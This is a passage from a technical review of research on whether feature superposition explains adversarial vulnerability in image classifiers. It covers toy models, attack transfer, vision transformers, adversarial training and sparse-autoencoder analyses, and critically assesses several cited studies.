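Stevinson and colleagues (ICML 2026) built a classifier on the same principle. Its input **x** contains several numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. An encoder **E** compresses the input into a few activations, **h** = **Ex**, and the logit of class c is **w**_c · **h**. Because the correct class follows from the input, they could recompute it after an attack, whereas an experimenter using photographs has to assume it hasn't changed. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct class did not.

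For an original class o and a target class t, a perturbation **δ** changes the target's margin over the original class by

(**w**_t − **w**_o) · **Eδ** = (**E**ᵀ(**w**_t − **w**_o)) · **δ**.

For a **δ** of fixed length, this product is largest when **δ** is parallel to the other vector. The best perturbation within an L2 budget ε is therefore

**δ*** = ε **E**ᵀ(**w**_t − **w**_o) / ‖**E**ᵀ(**w**_t − **w**_o)‖₂.

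The difference between the class vectors gives the direction to move the activations, and the transposed encoder converts that direction into changes to the input. This is the normalised gradient step of L2 PGD. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so one step of length ε is enough. The formula maximises the target's lead over only one other class, so a third class may still score highest.

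The derivation doesn't require overlapping features, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of vulnerability. Superposition determines which inputs the attack changes. In the trained toy networks, the encoder writes the evidence for a class along nearly the same direction from which the network reads it, so the change to an input that belongs to class i is proportional to **w**_i · (**w**_t − **w**_o). This is zero for every class except the original and the target if all class vectors are at right angles, but when they overlap, the attack also changes the inputs of other classes.

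For example, suppose there are five classes with one input each, and the class vectors point to the corners of a pentagon in numerical order. An attacker wants to change the answer from class 1 to class 2 with an L2 budget of 0.1.

| Class | Clean evidence | Change | Evidence after attack | Clean logit | Logit after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.600 | −0.037 | 0.563 | 0.593 | 0.500 |
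| 2 (target) | 0.400 | +0.037 | 0.437 | 0.455 | 0.547 |
| 3 | 0.100 | +0.060 | 0.160 | −0.312 | −0.161 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | −0.647 | −0.647 |
| 5 | 0.100 | −0.060 | 0.040 | −0.088 | −0.239 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now outputs class 2. The largest changes are to the inputs of classes 3 and 5, which seem unrelated to the decision. If each class had its own dimension, the logits would equal the evidence, and an attack could change the network's output only by also changing the correct answer. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class vector to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

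### Why a rotation changes nothing and a new order does

In the example from Gupta and colleagues, two networks whose activations differ by a rotation respond identically to every pixel perturbation, though not to perturbations of the activations. The formula for the best attack agrees. If a matrix **Q** rotates both the encoder and the class vectors, the best perturbation points along

(**QE**)ᵀ(**Qw**_t − **Qw**_o) = **E**ᵀ**Q**ᵀ**Q**(**w**_t − **w**_o) = **E**ᵀ(**w**_t − **w**_o),

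because **Q**ᵀ**Q** is the identity for any rotation or reflection.

The attack depends on the angles between the class vectors, so it can fail on a network that arranges the same classes in a different order. Five classes can be arranged around a pentagon in 12 different orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same order. The next table shows the results of applying the example's perturbation to three networks that all classify the clean input as class 1.

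| Order of classes around the pentagon | Share of the effect on the margin that carries over | Class reported after attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, rotated or mirrored | 100% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 64% | 1 |
| 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 | 0% | 1 |

In the second network, classes 3 and 4 have swapped positions, and the attack narrowly fails, with a final margin of −0.02. In the third, the effects of the five changes cancel completely, so the activations do not change. All three networks store the same five features in two dimensions with the same amount of superposition, so partial transfer here comes only from differences in how they arrange those features.

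Stevinson and colleagues tested this by controlling which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. In one version the inputs were independent, in another they came in pairs, and in the third each class tended to be active with its neighbours in a fixed circular order. They trained ten networks from different random seeds on each version and compared the angles between class vectors in all 45 pairs of networks. They also tried attacks built on one network against the others.

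| Correlations in the data | Similarity of layout, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity of layout, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Circular order | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

When the inputs are independent, any order that separates the classes works, so each training seed produces its own order. When the inputs have circular correlations, only one layout works well, up to rotation and reflection. Real photographs also have a shared structure, since cats look more like dogs than like trucks, and separately trained classifiers could learn similar layouts as a result.

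A 2026 replication of these toy experiments found the same trend with targeted attacks, though the transfer rates differed for the two correlated versions. It also complicates Stevinson and colleagues' suggestion that the layouts arise because features that often occur together move apart to avoid interference. In the replication, such features stayed close to right angles when there was enough room, but strongly coupled pairs ended up pointing in nearly the same direction under a tight bottleneck.

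### How much the toy tests establish

To test whether PGD finds the predicted perturbation **δ***, Stevinson and colleagues ran untargeted L2 attacks with a budget of 0.2 and measured the cosine similarity between **δ*** and each successful perturbation. It averaged 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions gave 0.00. Adding a ReLU to the logits hardly changed the result for the two larger sizes.

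These cosines are weak evidence about superposition. In a linear model, every PGD gradient is a weighted sum of vectors **E**ᵀ(**w**_j − **w**_o), so PGD matches the formula whenever one wrong class dominates the sum. The replication confirms this. Its targeted attacks on every ordered pair of classes had cosines above 0.96 with the optimum. The match was just as close when each class had its own dimension, although those attacks failed. Untargeted cosines were 1.00 at all three sizes, probably because the replication let PGD keep improving the perturbation after the label changed.

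The random baseline is also too easy to beat. When the replication kept only random directions that succeeded as attacks, their average cosine with the optimum was 0.64 in the smallest model and 0.21 in the largest. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, gives a more independent test. Under a budget of 0.1, its perturbations still pointed partly in the predicted direction, with a cosine of 0.55 with the optimum in the largest model.

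Changing the amount of overlap is a better test of the cause. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts when there were as many dimensions as classes. They then held the number of dimensions m fixed and added classes. The table shows robust accuracy under a budget of 0.2, with the replication's figures beside theirs.

| Classes per dimension | m = 2, original | m = 2, replication | m = 5, original | m = 5, replication |
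|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Robustness falls as crowding increases in all four columns, so the main result holds. The replication also found that attacks succeeded more often between classes whose vectors overlapped more. Adding classes also tends to bring the two strongest classes closer together, so a given amount of interference overturns more decisions, which probably explains some of the drop in robustness.

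Stevinson and colleagues also interpreted their table as showing that more dimensions help even when the ratio of classes to dimensions stays the same, but the replication supported this secondary claim less well. Five dimensions were worse than two at a ratio of 2, no better at 3, and better only at 4. The replication trained its networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which may explain its higher figures for two dimensions. For five dimensions, it used a stronger attack with random starts, larger steps and five restarts. The original paper describes that attack, but the code released with the paper omits parts of it.

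### Bystander classes in vision transformers

A real classifier has many nonlinear layers between the pixels and the class vectors. To test their account on such classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues trained 12-layer vision transformers with a narrow layer of m activations just before the logits. They then checked whether the overlap between class vectors predicts how an attack affects classes other than the original and the target. In one example, an attack that changed the predicted class from "truck" to "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship".

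The predicted effect on class c is **w**_c · (**w**_t − **w**_o), which can be computed from the last layer's weights alone. The observed effect is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the pixels, multiplied by the perturbation. For each successful attack, they calculated the correlation between the two effects over the bystander classes. They left out the original and target classes, which would have inflated the correlation. The budget was 2/255, apparently under L-infinity, and they don't state whether these attacks were targeted.

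| Activations before the logits, CIFAR-10 | Average overlap of class vectors | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 58.7% | 0.80 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 79.0% | 0.69 | 96.6% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.4% | 0.46 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.3% | 0.33 | 97.2% |

The correlation also fell on three other datasets as the bottleneck widened, though less steeply on those with more classes. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 activations to 0.34 with 100.

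The transformer with the highest correlation was also a poor classifier, with 58.7 per cent accuracy. The ResNet-50 results suggest that the correlation does not merely reflect a damaged network, because the tightest bottleneck lowered accuracy by less than three points and the correlation was still 0.80.

The effect can also appear without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers that had no bottleneck, using different strengths of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Even with the weakest penalty, 29 of the 384 possible directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the last activations. The strongest penalty reduced this to six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

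But part of the correlation follows from the algebra. Let **J** be the network's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each of the m activations changes with each pixel value. The gradient of class c's logit is then **J**ᵀ**w**_c. A gradient step that raises the target's margin over the original class moves the pixels along **J**ᵀ(**w**_t − **w**_o), so it changes the logit of class c in proportion to

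**w**_c · **JJ**ᵀ(**w**_t − **w**_o).

This differs from the predicted effect only by the matrix **JJ**ᵀ in the middle. If changing the pixels could move the activations equally easily in every direction, that matrix would be a multiple of the identity, and the correlation for such a step would be exactly 1 in any network, robust or not.

With two activations, the match stays fairly close even if pixel changes of the same length move the activations twice as far in one direction as in the other. The angle between **w**_t − **w**_o and **JJ**ᵀ(**w**_t − **w**_o) is then at most about 37 degrees, so its cosine is at least 0.8. If the class vectors are spread fairly evenly around the plane, the correlation over the classes will be close to that cosine. With ten activations and ten classes, the class vectors are nearly at right angles, so the predicted effects on bystanders are all close to zero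 and there is little variation to predict. Both the high figure and the low one are roughly what the algebra would give.

These results show that the earlier layers don't distort the geometry of the last one very much, which wasn't certain in advance. They don't show how much of the network's vulnerability comes from overlapping class vectors. The success of the attacks is better evidence of that than their shape. As the bottleneck widened from two activations to ten, average overlap fell by four-fifths, but the transformers' accuracy under an L-infinity attack of 2/255 rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent. The most crowded network kept about 20 per cent of its clean accuracy in the same test, slightly more than the least crowded one, which kept about 15 per cent.

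Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that vulnerability isn't just a symptom of a network with too little capacity. Accuracy on images with ordinary damage such as blur fell along with clean accuracy, from 77.2 to 50.2 per cent, as the bottleneck tightened, but accuracy under attack was low throughout. Their argument seems right, but the figures also suggest that most of the vulnerability in these transformers arises before the last layer. It could come from superposition among the unnamed features in the earlier layers or from something else.

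Their conclusion allows for this, since it claims only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary. They also say that an attack will use whichever weakness takes the smallest perturbation to exploit. In the toy models, superposition is the only weakness available.

The account of transfer also rests mainly on the toy models, which supplied all the transfer rates. The transformers do meet one of its conditions, since networks trained from different seeds had similar patterns of overlap between their class vectors, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10. However, when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet photographs, it reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its class vectors were about equally spaced, in an order that varied with the seed. The pentagon example implies that attacks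 that rely on the last layer's overlap should transfer poorly between such networks.

### Making networks robust to see whether overlap falls

If overlap causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce overlap. Elhage and colleagues tested this briefly in 2022. Adversarial training did reduce superposition in their toy models, but eliminating it required training on perturbations 80 per cent as long as the input.

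Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis ran a fuller test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, which argues that superposition may be the main reason attacks work. Their toy networks compressed 100 features into 20 activations and had no classes to target. The attack added a little noise to avoid masked gradients, then took one gradient step to increase the reconstruction error. The L2 budget was again a tenth of the input's length.

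They trained 30 networks on data of increasing sparsity. Superposition and vulnerability rose together, except that vulnerability dipped where the features had settled into opposite pairs. This layout may be safer because opposite features interfere only negatively, and the ReLU removes negative readings. Adversarial training, which used a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, lowered both superposition and vulnerability. In the networks they examined closely, it roughly halved the average interference between features.

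Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than others with the same number of features per dimension, so the amount of superposition did not fully explain robustness. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some feature layouts are more robust than others. This fits the reordered pentagon example, where the layout alone determined whether an attack worked.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features such a network drops. He used the same kind of toy model and L2 attack, but multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, calling the large ones robust and the small ones non-robust. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four levels of sparsity. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels of sparsity.

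This result connects superposition to the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, but the settings make the outcome almost inevitable. The attack budget depends on the average input length, which comes almost entirely from the large features. With the published settings, the budget is roughly 1, while an active small feature has a value of about 0.2. The attack can therefore change any small feature by several times its value, so a network gains very little by reproducing one. The experiment illustrates how robust training could free up room in a layer, but it doesn't show that the non-robust features of photographs behave this way.

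### Sparse autoencoders on ResNets

In a trained image classifier, the features have to be estimated, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. It converts a layer's activations **h** into a much longer list **z** of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

**z** = ReLU(**W**_enc **h** + **b**),  **h**′ = **W**_dec **z**.

Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖**h** − **h**′‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of **z**, which forces the autoencoder to represent each image with few nonzero entries. Another version keeps only the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of **W**_dec is a direction in activation space, and researchers treat these directions as estimates of the layer's features.

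Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four ResNet18 classifiers for ImageNet. Other researchers had trained one of the classifiers normally and the other three adversarially, with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders, limited to 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time, rebuilt the activations more accurately for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since a layer with fewer and less entangled features should be easier to rebuild from a small number of them.

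They say they know of no other change that could lower the error, but robust training could also do so by making a layer's activations vary in fewer directions. A short list would then describe the activations better whether or not the features overlapped. Shi and colleagues also think that untested alternatives limit what the reconstruction error can show about interference. The set-up is also unclear, because the paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256 to 2,048 channels. Those widths belong to the larger ResNet-50, while a standard ResNet18 has 64 to 512.

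Gorton and Lewis also expected that, if attacks work through interference, attacked images would activate more features than clean ones. Consistent with this, the number of active features rose under PGD, reaching 2.8 times the clean count in the last block. They don't state the attack's norm or budget. In September 2025 they corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images, and the 2.8-fold figure agrees with the corrected plot.

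The increase could also arise because an autoencoder trained on clean images may need many entries to describe any activations unlike those in its training data, and attacks are known to produce unusual activations. Comparing attacked images with other unusual images that move the activations just as far would distinguish between the two explanations.

A preliminary test by Stevinson and colleagues suggests that these extra features carry much of the attack's effect. They attacked 10,000 images under an L-infinity budget of 0.02, using CLIP's image encoder, and replaced the activations of one layer at a time with an autoencoder's reconstruction. At three of the four layers they report, 99 per cent of clean images were still classified correctly, while accuracy on attacked images rose only from 0 to 1 or 2 per cent. The reconstruction contains only what the autoencoder's features can express,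 so for most images the attack did not depend on what the reconstruction left out. At the last layer, 11 per cent of the attacked images were classified correctly again, but 14 per cent of the clean ones were misclassified.

The strongest evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer spreads its activation over the features. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

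F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy models, where the true value is known, the correlation between the measure and the true value was 0.94.

If superposition causes vulnerability, F should fall whenever a network becomes more robust. Bereska and colleagues found that F sometimes rose and sometimes fell under adversarial training with PGD. It as much as doubled on tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60 per cent on tasks with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones.

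Bereska and colleagues explain this by how hard the task is for a network of a given size. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop some. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, because sorting ImageNet into 1,000 classes leaves a ResNet18 much less spare capacity than sorting CIFAR-10 into ten. But the two groups also measured different things. F can rise without any new features if a network uses its existing ones more evenly, and Bereska and colleagues recommend it only for comparing networks, not for counting features.
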